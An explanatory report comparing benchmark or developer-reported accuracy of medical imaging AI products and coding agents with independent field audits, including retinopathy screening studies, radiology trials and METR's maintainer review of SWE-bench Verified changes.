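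The low sensitivities don't mean that the worst algorithm missed half of all dangerous disease. The software was supposed to flag any retinopathy and any ungradable set of photographs. Using the grades that Lee and colleagues report, the screening visits that needed a flag break down as follows:

| VA grade | Visits | Share of those needing a flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ungradable | 3,861 | 46% |
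| Mild retinopathy | 3,321 | 39% |
| Moderate, severe or proliferative | 1,283 | 15% |

Most of the sensitivity score depended on whether the software recognised poor photographs and very early disease. In Seattle, where staff didn't routinely use drops to widen patients' pupils, 16.2% of visits were ungradable. In Atlanta, where staff routinely used drops and technicians retook poor photographs, 2.5% were ungradable. The algorithms did better overall in Atlanta. Lee and colleagues put the prevalence of retinopathy at 30% in Seattle and 15% in Atlanta, but those figures include ungradable visits. Without them, graders found retinopathy at 13.7% and 12.3% of visits, so most of the difference in reported prevalence came from ungradable photographs.

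Specialists also regraded the photographs from 735 visits without seeing the original grades. Against this stricter reference standard, the VA's graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. Algorithms E and F had higher sensitivity (92.7%) but lower specificity, and only algorithm G was statistically similar to the graders on both measures.

The most worrying result was for proliferative retinopathy. Among gradable photographs in the regraded sample, the VA's graders caught every case, while algorithm A caught 74.4%. The percentage and the reported p-value are consistent with 11 missed cases out of 43. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 60% to 85%, but even catching 85% of cases would be dangerous in a product used to send patients home without a human check.

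### Eight named products in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, and up to three people grade each set of photographs. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could do the first round of grading. In the proposed system, people would grade only the photographs the software flagged, and patients it cleared would return to routine screening.

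The team invited 25 vendors, and eight took part. They processed about 1.2 million images from 202,886 visits to the North East London screening programme in 2021 and 2022. None of the vendors had used this programme's images to develop their products. The patients were 32% White, 17% Black and 39% South Asian. The results cover the 201,438 visits with complete grades.

*Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Vendors first received 6,268 older images to check that their software worked on the hospital's server. The researchers then ran each product on the main dataset themselves, without giving the software the human grades or any patient details. Processing took 0.24 to 45 seconds per visit before the team ran several copies of the slower products at once.

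The reference standard was the final human grade for the patient's worse eye. A product's result counted as positive if the product detected any retinopathy or couldn't assess the photographs.

| Product | Sensitivity, referable retinopathy | Sensitivity, proliferative retinopathy | Non-referable visits flagged | All visits flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
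| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 97.5% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

The products were good at finding serious disease. Sensitivity ranged from 96.7% to 99.8% for moderate-to-severe retinopathy and from 95.8% to 99.5% for proliferative retinopathy. At those rates, each missed about 10 to 83 of the 1,978 proliferative cases. Overall sensitivity was lower because 76% of referable cases were mild retinopathy with maculopathy, for which sensitivity ranged from 79.5% to 98.3%.

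For some products, high sensitivity came with many false positives. NEC's software had the highest sensitivity, but it flagged 61.4% of visits at which graders saw no retinopathy, compared with 4.3% for MONA. People would have to grade nearly three-quarters of all visits with NEC and less than a quarter with MONA. EyeArt had far fewer false positives than NEC, and its sensitivity was only half a percentage point lower.

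Rudnicka and colleagues concluded that all eight products did as well as or better than the first human grader on moderate or worse disease. That depends on how the graders are scored. The first graders marked 95.8% of proliferative cases as referable but noticed at least some retinopathy in 98.4%. The software got credit for detecting any retinopathy, so 98.4% is the fairer comparison, and five of the eight products fell below it. But the reference standard favoured the graders, because a second person checked only 10% of the visits at which the first had found no disease.

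Most of the cases the software missed were not urgent. Out of 18,887 referable cases in people with good eyesight, each product missed 5 to 24 cases that the programme had referred urgently for retinopathy. Also flagging everyone with poor eyesight would have raised the lowest sensitivity for referable disease among the products from 84% to 87%.

The study qualifies as a field audit of the software's output because independent researchers conducted it using real patients' photographs. But the software processed stored images, and no patient's care depended on the results. Unlike the Thai fieldwork, the study couldn't show how nurses would respond to rejected images or whether patients would attend follow-up appointments.

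### How leaving out ungradable photographs raises sensitivity

The sensitivities for referable disease in the table exclude 5,622 visits (2.8% of the total) where human graders couldn't grade the photographs. Rudnicka and colleagues also published results that count these visits among those the software should flag.

MONA flagged 84.2% of the 24,479 referable cases, or about 20,600. Ungradable visits should also have been flagged, which brings the total to 30,101, and MONA flagged 75.2% of these, or about 22,600. It must therefore have flagged about 2,000 of the ungradable visits, or 36%, and cleared the rest.

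In general, let S be the sensitivity for gradable cases, q the share of ungradable visits that the software flags, and w the ungradable share of all visits that need a flag. The combined sensitivity is (1 − w)S + wq, so leaving out the ungradable visits raises the published figure by

S − [(1 − w)S + wq] = w(S − q)

For MONA, w is 5,622 / 30,101, or 18.7%, and the increase is 0.187 × (84.2 − 36) = 9 points. Ungradable visits were only 2.8% of the total, but their effect is large because most of the other visits were healthy and don't count towards sensitivity.

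| Product | Without ungradable visits | With ungradable visits | Share of ungradable visits flagged (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 96% |
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 84% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 92.3% | 77% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 83.0% | 65% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 83.5% | 56% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 78.5% | 56% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 51% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 36% |

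The NHS requires its human graders to have a sensitivity above 85%. Six products meet this standard when ungradable visits are excluded, but only three do when they are included. Some of the patients cleared at ungradable visits will have had healthy eyes, but the human graders couldn't tell which, and under the proposed system nobody would have looked again until the next screening.

### Results by ethnicity and age

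For moderate or worse disease, each product's sensitivity usually varied by less than 2 percentage points between ethnic groups. The differences were larger for referable disease as a whole, and they didn't all favour the same group. DRISTi's sensitivity was 91.0% for White patients and 83.9% for Black patients, while MONA's was 82.5% and 84.0%. EyeArt wrongly flagged 35.8% of White patients' non-referable visits and 48.1% of Black patients', while DRISTi wrongly flagged 54.4% and 37.8%. Rudnicka and colleagues found no systematic bias across the eight products, but a hospital buying one product should check that product's results.

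Age made a bigger difference. MONA's sensitivity for referable disease was 90.2% in people under 30 and 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. With ungradable visits included, the figures were 87.4% and 59.1%. Older people are more likely to have cataracts or small pupils, which make the retina harder to photograph. Human graders also had more difficulty with older people's images. In data from two London programmes, first graders recognised 99.4% of active proliferative cases as referable in the youngest group and 91.7% in the oldest. DRISTi, however, was more sensitive in the oldest group (88.9%) than in the youngest (79.4%).

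### Four products in Tanzania

The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a test of four named products on 2,068 photographs from 689 people in Kilimanjaro, Tanzania. Graders from the English screening programme provided the reference standard and found referable retinopathy in 379 people (55%), compared with 12% of visits in London.

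| Product | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medios AI/Remidio | 93.7% | 70.3% |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | 72.9% |
| MONA | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| Ophtai | 83.9% | 79.0% |

Leaving out ungradable images raised the range of sensitivities from 83.9–93.7% to 91.2–96.6%. Three products found all 93 cases of proliferative retinopathy, and SELENA+ missed one.

The English study also tested products from three of these vendors. Remidio's sensitivity with ungradable visits included was 80.3% in London and 93.7% in Tanzania, but its specificity was lower in Tanzania, at 70.3% compared with 80.9%. MONA also had higher sensitivity and lower specificity in Tanzania, while OphtAI's sensitivity was almost the same in both places and its specificity was slightly higher in Tanzania. The software versions may have differed, and people in the Tanzanian study were much more likely to have advanced disease,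 which is easier to detect. The Tanzanian study, with only 689 people, was too small to identify a best product, but the comparison shows that a hospital can't assume a product will have the same sensitivity and specificity as it had in another country.

### Why the English results were better than the American ones

Different definitions of a positive case could explain much of the gap between the American sensitivities (51% to 86%) and the English ones (84% to 99%). The English results allow a rough check, because they include each product's flag rate for mild retinopathy without maculopathy, which isn't referable in England. MONA flagged 44% of these visits, 36% of the ungradable ones and about 98% of those with moderate or worse disease. With the American mix of cases, its sensitivity would be

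0.46 × 36% + 0.39 × 44% + 0.15 × 98% ≈ 49%

The same calculation gives 92% for EyeArt, and the other six products fall between 49% and 92%. This range is much closer to the American results than to England's published range. The calculation assumes that the products would work equally well on American photographs and leaves out maculopathy among the mild American cases, so it can't give the exact size of the effect.

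The English photographs were also easier to read. English staff routinely widened patients' pupils, and 2.8% of visits were ungradable, compared with 11.1% in the American data. The English team also tested newer software, since Lee and colleagues had submitted their paper by July 2020, almost two years before the English team sent its first invitations.

Algorithm A missed about a quarter of proliferative cases even in gradable photographs, whereas no product in the English study missed more than 4.2%. Algorithm A may have improved, or its vendor may not have taken part in the English study, but the results are anonymous, so readers cannot tell.

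### Vendors that stayed away

Only 5 of the 23 companies that Lee and colleagues invited took part, and in England, only 8 of 25 did. In Tanzania, the researchers identified 26 systems and tested four, partly because some vendors refused or didn't reply. Companies that expect to do well have more reason to volunteer. One vendor withdrew from the English study because it wasn't confident its software would perform well on the data.

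Because vendors chose whether to take part, the published results probably make the industry look better than it is, and untested products could have a sensitivity below the lowest one published. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the vendors who volunteered may have developed their software on patients similar to London's. Self-selection doesn't distort the results of the products that were tested, so EyeArt's 98.2% would be the same if every other vendor had joined.

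Google and the maker of IDx-DR were invited to both the American and the English studies but took part in neither, so neither study has results for their products to compare with the two best-known early results. Their absence isn't evidence that the products are inaccurate. Fajtl and colleagues also report withdrawals because a product couldn't run offline, couldn't be ready within six months or didn't give results specific to retinopathy.

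Lee and colleagues offered anonymity to encourage companies to join, but a smaller share joined than in England, where vendors knew that the researchers would publish their names. The chance of an NHS contract may have made the English study more attractive, so this is weak evidence that naming vendors doesn't put them off. OphtAI, Eyenuk (which makes EyeArt) and Retmarker took part in both studies, but because the American study kept vendors anonymous, nobody outside that project can tell whether their products improved. Cleland and colleagues, four of whom worked on the English study, want named comparisons to become standard. They also want the list of invited companies published, so that buyers can ask those that declined why they did.

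## Radiology software: cleared products on X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

In *Medical Imaging*, a presentation at a US National Academies workshop in April 2026, Flanders counted 1,451 AI devices that the FDA had cleared for sale, 1,104 of them in radiology. Clearance usually means that the FDA considers a product about as safe and effective as one already on the market. It doesn't guarantee that the product will be as accurate in a new hospital as it was in the developer's tests.

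### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained models to detect signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays. The study used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Its main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

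One model, trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai, had these results on new images:

| Test images | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model did much better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone, which suggests it was using more than signs of pneumonia. The hospital itself was a strong clue, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. In the combined test set, about 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. A rule that scores images by hospital alone, with Mount Sinai's higher, therefore has an AUC of about (0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule and got 0.861.

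They also trained a model to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right helped, but most regions of an image were enough without them. Within Mount Sinai, a model correctly classified all 6,254 images as coming from either the inpatient wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had an inverted colour scheme, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even software built for a single hospital could use differences between scanners to predict it.

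To test whether differences in prevalence caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the models' internal scores rose and their scores in Indiana fell. The Indiana scores are imprecise because they rest on only 39 pneumonia cases, but a developer who saw only the internal scores would have picked the model that did worst in Indiana.

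These were research models, but cleared products can have similar weaknesses. At the same workshop, Judy Gichoya cited a study in her slides in which commercial tools for grading knee arthritis changed their predictions when researchers flipped the X-ray horizontally, which doesn't change how much arthritis it shows.

### How often algorithms do worse on outside data

External validation means testing a model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies that had done this for 86 algorithms. According to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, 70 of the 86 (81%) did at least slightly worse on the external data. The drop was at least modest for 42 (49%) and substantial for 21 (24%).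 Yu and colleagues counted a drop as substantial if it was at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, such as a fall in AUC from 0.90 to 0.80.

The 24% is more informative than the 81%, because even if outside data made no difference, about half of the algorithms would have a slightly lower external score by chance.

Training on more images or on images from more institutions did not significantly reduce the drop. This is surprising, because training on data from many hospitals should make a model less likely to rely on features specific to one. However, the studies covered very different diseases and types of scan, and Yu and colleagues could not combine them into one estimate. They also warned against taking a good external result at face value. The algorithm whose score rose the most was tested externally on breast ultrasound images with very obvious examples.

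### Seven chest X-ray products in Sheffield

In May 2026, Ahmed Maiter and colleagues at Sheffield Teaching Hospitals published a comparison in *Radiology* of seven commercial products that look for lung cancer on chest X-rays. On X-rays from 5,235 patients, the products' positive predictive values ranged from 1.5% to 28.4%. Hall (2026) reports in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* that all seven had the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the EU, and that one, Qure.ai's qXR, also had FDA clearance. The other makers were Annalise.ai, Gleamer, InferVision, Milvue, Oxipit and Rayscape.

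*Commercial AI varies in lung cancer detection* used consecutive X-rays that family doctors had requested for any reason between July 2020 and February 2021. It counted a patient as having cancer if the hospital's lung cancer team had confirmed it by August 2021 and the tumour was visible on the X-ray in retrospect. Seventy-two patients met both conditions. About 12 more had a confirmed cancer that nobody could see on the X-ray even in retrospect, and the main results don't count these as misses.

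| | Sensitivity | Cancers detected, out of 72 | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range for the seven products | 20.8%–77.8% | 15–56 | 58.9%–98.4% |
| Radiologists' original reports | 59.7% | 43 | 98.6% |

Three products detected more cancers than the radiologists had, and four detected fewer. All seven raised more false alarms, with between 10 and 2,039 extra. If every extra false alarm led to a CT scan, it would cost the hospital between £1,200 and £244,000. Most false alarms occurred because the software mistook another abnormality for a tumour. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* also reports that three products found nothing on an 86-year-old woman's X-ray, even though it had a classic sign of cancer.

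More false alarms did not always mean more cancers detected. The lowest overall accuracy was 58.7%, or about 3,073 correct results. At the lowest specificity of 58.9%, about 3,041 of those were patients without a visible cancer, which leaves about 32 cancers detected. So at least one product flagged some 2,100 people by mistake and still detected fewer cancers than the radiologists. This fits the positive predictive value of 1.5%, which is barely higher than the 1.4% of all patients who had a visible cancer.

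Different thresholds account for some of the spread in the products' yes-or-no answers. But six of the products also gave a continuous score, so they can be compared without a threshold. Their AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 and differed in 9 of the 15 possible pairs, so some products were better than others at telling X-rays with cancer from those without. According to the imaging company RT Medical, the published results don't show which product got which score, so buyers can't use them to choose.

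The makers' evidence often measures how well readers perform with the software, rather than how well the software performs alone. *Artificial intelligence as a clinical ally in lung cancer detection*, an opinion paper in favour of Gleamer's ChestView, cites a study of more than 500 patients in which readers' sensitivity for lung nodules rose by 12 percentage points and their reading time fell from 81 to 56 seconds when they used the software. These results could be true even if ChestView did badly in Sheffield, where the researchers tested the software without a reader.

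The study covered only one hospital with one X-ray system, and the makers may have updated their products since. It is still much better evidence for a British hospital than a developer's own test set. According to EMJ, the government gave 12 English imaging networks £21 million in 2023 to deploy AI, including lung cancer tools, although the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence had judged the evidence insufficient for routine use.

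### Why most flagged patients don't have cancer

Test sets for radiology software often contain a much higher proportion of disease cases than a clinic would see, because researchers need enough cases to measure sensitivity. This makes positive predictive value, the share of flagged scans that actually show the disease, much higher in the test set than in a clinic. Suppose a product with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% reads 10,000 X-rays. If half of them show the disease, the product flags 4,500 correctly and 250 wrongly, so about 95% of its flags are correct. If only 1% show the disease, it flags 90 correctly and 495 wrongly, so about 15% are correct.

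| | Half have the disease | 1% have the disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the disease | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Positive predictive value | 95% | 15% |

Working in odds is a shortcut. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Starting odds of 1 to 1 become 18 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99.

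An earlier comparison of seven chest X-ray products used an enriched test set in which 144 of 386 patients (37%) had a nodule, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Four out of seven AI algorithms offer better lung nodule detection*. HospiMedica's *AI Outperforms Human Readers in Detecting Lung Nodules on X-Rays* reports AUCs from that comparison for three of the companies later tested in Sheffield: 0.90 for Annalise.ai, 0.88 for Oxipit and 0.86 for Milvue, compared with 0.81 for human readers. Those AUCs are within the range from Sheffield, so the enriched set didn't obviously exaggerate the products' ability to rank X-rays. But the imaginary product above would have a positive predictive value of about 91% in that set and 20% in Sheffield.

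In *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested Lunit's software on X-rays from a US lung cancer screening trial. Two of them worked for Lunit. The software had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 83% for cancer, but only 3% of the X-rays it flagged showed a cancer.

Prevalence and accuracy can also fall together. Zech and colleagues trained a model at Mount Sinai and set its threshold to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. Its positive predictive value was 48% at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at NIH. Specificity fell from 43% to 18%, but most of the drop in positive predictive value came from the lower prevalence at NIH. If specificity had stayed at 43%, the positive predictive value there would still have been only 2%.

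### Brain haemorrhages and faster diagnosis

In most hospitals a radiologist also reads the scan, so the practical question is whether radiologists do better with the software. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) studied a product that flags head CT scans with possible bleeding in the brain. Aidoc made the product, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. Radiologists at one US centre read 3,716 scans without the software in May and June 2021, and 6,238 with it that autumn.

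| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Mean time to report a haemorrhage | 147.1 minutes | 149.9 minutes |

Only the drop in specificity was statistically significant. These rates would mean about four fewer missed haemorrhages and 24 more false alarms over the 6,238 scans from the second period. The radiologists already caught nearly every haemorrhage, so there were very few misses for the software to prevent.

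This was a before-and-after study, so other changes between spring and autumn could have affected the results. The expert panel reviewed every scan on which the software and the radiologist disagreed, but only some of those on which they agreed, so it may have overlooked haemorrhages that both had missed. A hospital with less experienced readers or long delays might benefit more from the software.

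Flanders reports that a commercial haemorrhage-detection product had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 97.6% in everyday use. It detected 95.0% of haemorrhages larger than 10 mm but 74.8% of smaller ones, and its sensitivity was 86.2% for acute bleeding but 54.8% for chronic bleeding. At those rates, it would catch about 83% of haemorrhages at a hospital where nine in ten were acute and the rest chronic, but about 74% at a clinic where four in ten were chronic. Flanders also showed monitoring data for a haemorrhage-detection product whose performance dropped rapidly after its use expanded to other hospitals, for reasons still under investigation.

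The largest test of this kind of software involved qXR, one of the products from the Sheffield comparison. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the LungIMPACT trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays at five NHS trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. On randomly chosen days, the software moved abnormal X-rays up the queue for immediate review. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer had a median time to diagnosis of 44 days with the software and 46 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, so reordering the X-rays did little to speed up later steps. The software and the radiologists disagreed on 30% of X-rays, and experts had to review these roughly 28,000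 cases.

In Munich, five radiologists read chest X-rays from 1,200 patients, once on their own and once with each of four commercial AI products. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports that no product consistently made the radiologists more accurate, and some led to more false positives.

### One mammography product in New York and Sweden

Transpara rates mammograms as low, intermediate or high risk. Before introducing it at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, Sarah Eskreis-Winkler and her colleagues there tested it on the center's own patients, many of whom had already had breast cancer or were at high risk of it. They presented the results in December 2025 at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. According to AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature*, the vendor's benchmark was that more than 90%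 of cancers would be rated intermediate or high risk.

Among 200 cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, the software rated 73% as high risk and 19% as intermediate. This total of 92% met the benchmark, but the software also marked the right place in only 80% of cases, so about 24 of the 200 cancers counted as successes even though the mark was somewhere else. A radiologist who looks at the wrong spot and sees nothing may well dismiss the warning.

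The software gave a high rating to 36% of another 200 cancers, which were diagnosed within 18 months of a normal result. Catching even some of these earlier would be valuable, but a radiologist would have to trust the software over their own reading. Trusting it too readily is also a risk. Gichoya's slides cite a mammography experiment in which inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20% when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

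Transpara did much better in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of more than 105,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. Radiologists could see the software's marks on suspicious mammograms, and they made every decision to call a woman back. Hernström and colleagues reported the detection results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. The trial team reported the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between one screening and the next, in *The Lancet* in 2026.

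| | With AI | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Mammogram readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With the software, radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do and detected 29% more cancers. Because screening also picks up slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, the more important result is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. There were 12% fewer of these, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, just within the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. The trial is therefore good evidence that the software can replace most second readings without increasing interval cancers, and weaker evidence that it reduces them.

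The way the trial used the software probably explains much of its success. A radiologist still read every mammogram, whatever its score, and a wrong score usually meant only that one radiologist read it instead of two. The women were also an ordinary screening population, whereas many at Memorial Sloan Kettering had already had surgery that can change how the breast looks on a mammogram. MASAI measured the software and the radiologists together, so its results include any tendency of the radiologists to ignore correct warnings or follow wrong ones. The results may not carry over to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save.

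Earlier mammography software had disappointed radiologists. The FDA cleared the first computer-aided detection product in 1998, and US clinics adopted the technology widely, although no one had run a trial like MASAI before they began paying for it. The software marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check after a first look, and most of the marks were false alarms. Fenton and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007 that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at clinics that introduced it and biopsies rose by about 20%, without a statistically significant gain in sensitivity. Lehman and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2015 that, across 625,625 mammograms, sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

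## Coding agents: SWE-bench scores and the judgement of project maintainers

The medical studies usually used a person's judgement as the reference standard. Coding benchmarks mostly use automated tests, which are easy to run and nearly always give the same result when repeated. But a test checks only what its author thought to check. The programmers who wrote the tests in SWE-bench Verified wanted to confirm that one particular human fix worked, and had no reason to consider other fixes an AI system might try.

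### From a bug report to a test

GitHub is a website where programmers share code, report problems (called issues) and propose changes (called pull requests). A project's maintainers merge a pull request if they want it in their code. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of issues that merged pull requests had resolved. The system under test is usually an agent, which is a language model with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code. The grader scores the agent's code with the hidden tests that came with the human fix.

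In a good task, any correct fix passes the hidden test. For example, a user of the mathematics library SymPy reported that a function crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test runs the function on that expression and checks the result. A task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn was much less fair. The issue reported that the software ignored an option called "copy". The maintainers decided to retire the option, and the hidden test requires a warning in the exact words they agreed on in a discussion that the agent can't see.

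OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. With SWE-bench's creators, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so easier tasks don't fully explain the increase.

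The tasks are small. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced programmer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. A company that wants an agent for week-long projects should therefore expect the difference in tasks to create a large gap between benchmark and deployment error rates, even if the grader is perfect.

### Scores in model launches

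OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified scores when it launched models, and also used them in its safety framework as one sign of how well a model could act without supervision. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, adds that companies use the scores to decide which tools to buy. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%.

Developers didn't always test their models on the same set of tasks. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, though Anthropic used all 500 for later launches. Developers commonly left out tasks that wouldn't run reliably on their computers. A model that solved 75% of 477 tasks would score between 71.6% and 76.2% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. The real effect is probably much smaller, since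 Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks in its own tests, and doing the same would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard by 0.1 points.

The scaffold, the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions, can matter far more. OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on an easier set of SWE-bench tasks with one scaffold and 28.3% with another. A customer who runs the same model in a different scaffold may get quite different results from those in the launch announcement.

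### Four maintainers and 296 changes

For its March 2026 study, METR (2026) used code changes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had written in Epoch AI's earlier test runs. It recruited four active maintainers by email, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and the models' pass rates on those issues were close to their rates on all 500.

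The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes: 265 that had passed the automated grader and 31 that had failed. They also reviewed 47 of the original human changes. They knew that people had written some of the changes but not which ones, although METR acknowledges that they may have guessed. AI-written code often has recognisable patterns, and the human changes were already part of the projects.

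METR asked the maintainers to review each change as they normally would, with two exceptions. The automated checks that usually run on a pull request weren't available, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them not to require new tests, which favoured the agents because they hadn't been told to write any.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had merged all of them. Some of the rejections were over matters of taste in the final details, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Some projects may also have become stricter since the original merges.

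### Working through the 68% adjustment

Maintainers who reject about a third of good human code presumably reject some good AI code too, so METR divided the AI merge rate by 0.68, the share of human code the maintainers accepted. A model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Let G be the grader's pass rate and M the maintainers' merge rate, both averaged over the five models. METR counted every change that failed the grader as one the maintainers would also reject, so both rates cover all attempts. It reports an unadjusted gap of 34.9 points and an adjusted gap of 24.2:

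G − M = 34.9

G − M / 0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives M × (1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so M is about 22.7% and G about 57.6%.

| | Automated grader | Maintainers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unadjusted | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| Divided by the rate for human changes | 57.6 / 1.00 = 57.6% | 22.7 / 0.68 = 33.4% | 24.2 points |

The adjustment does not change the grader's pass rate, because all the human changes pass the tests. Out of 100 attempts, about 58 passed the tests and about 33 were good enough to merge by the standard that the maintainers applied to human code. The about 25 that passed the tests but fell short of that standard are 42% of the passing changes, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

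Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject good code from agents as from humans. If they accepted some of the human changes because they recognised them, the true figure is below 68% and the gap is smaller than 24 points. Excusing the agents from writing tests makes the measured gap too small, since a normal review would have rejected more of their changes.

The 68% human rate is also imprecise, because it comes from only 47 changes. METR gives a standard error of 2.7 points for the 24-point adjusted gap, but this leaves out the uncertainty in the human rate. A 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from roughly 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the low end and about 30 points at the high end, which is large in either case.

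The gap shrank but persisted when METR used a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8, so fussiness about the last few details explains some of the gap but not most of it. The adjusted gap also appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the pytest figure may reflect one strict reviewer.

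### Why maintainers rejected code that passed

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the change didn't fix the issue properly or had bugs of its own.
- **Breaking other code:** the change fixed the issue but damaged something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the code was too long, ignored the project's conventions or had similar faults.

Rejections for the first two reasons mean that the tests missed a real fault. Code quality, which the tests don't measure, may not matter to a customer who only needs a script to work once.

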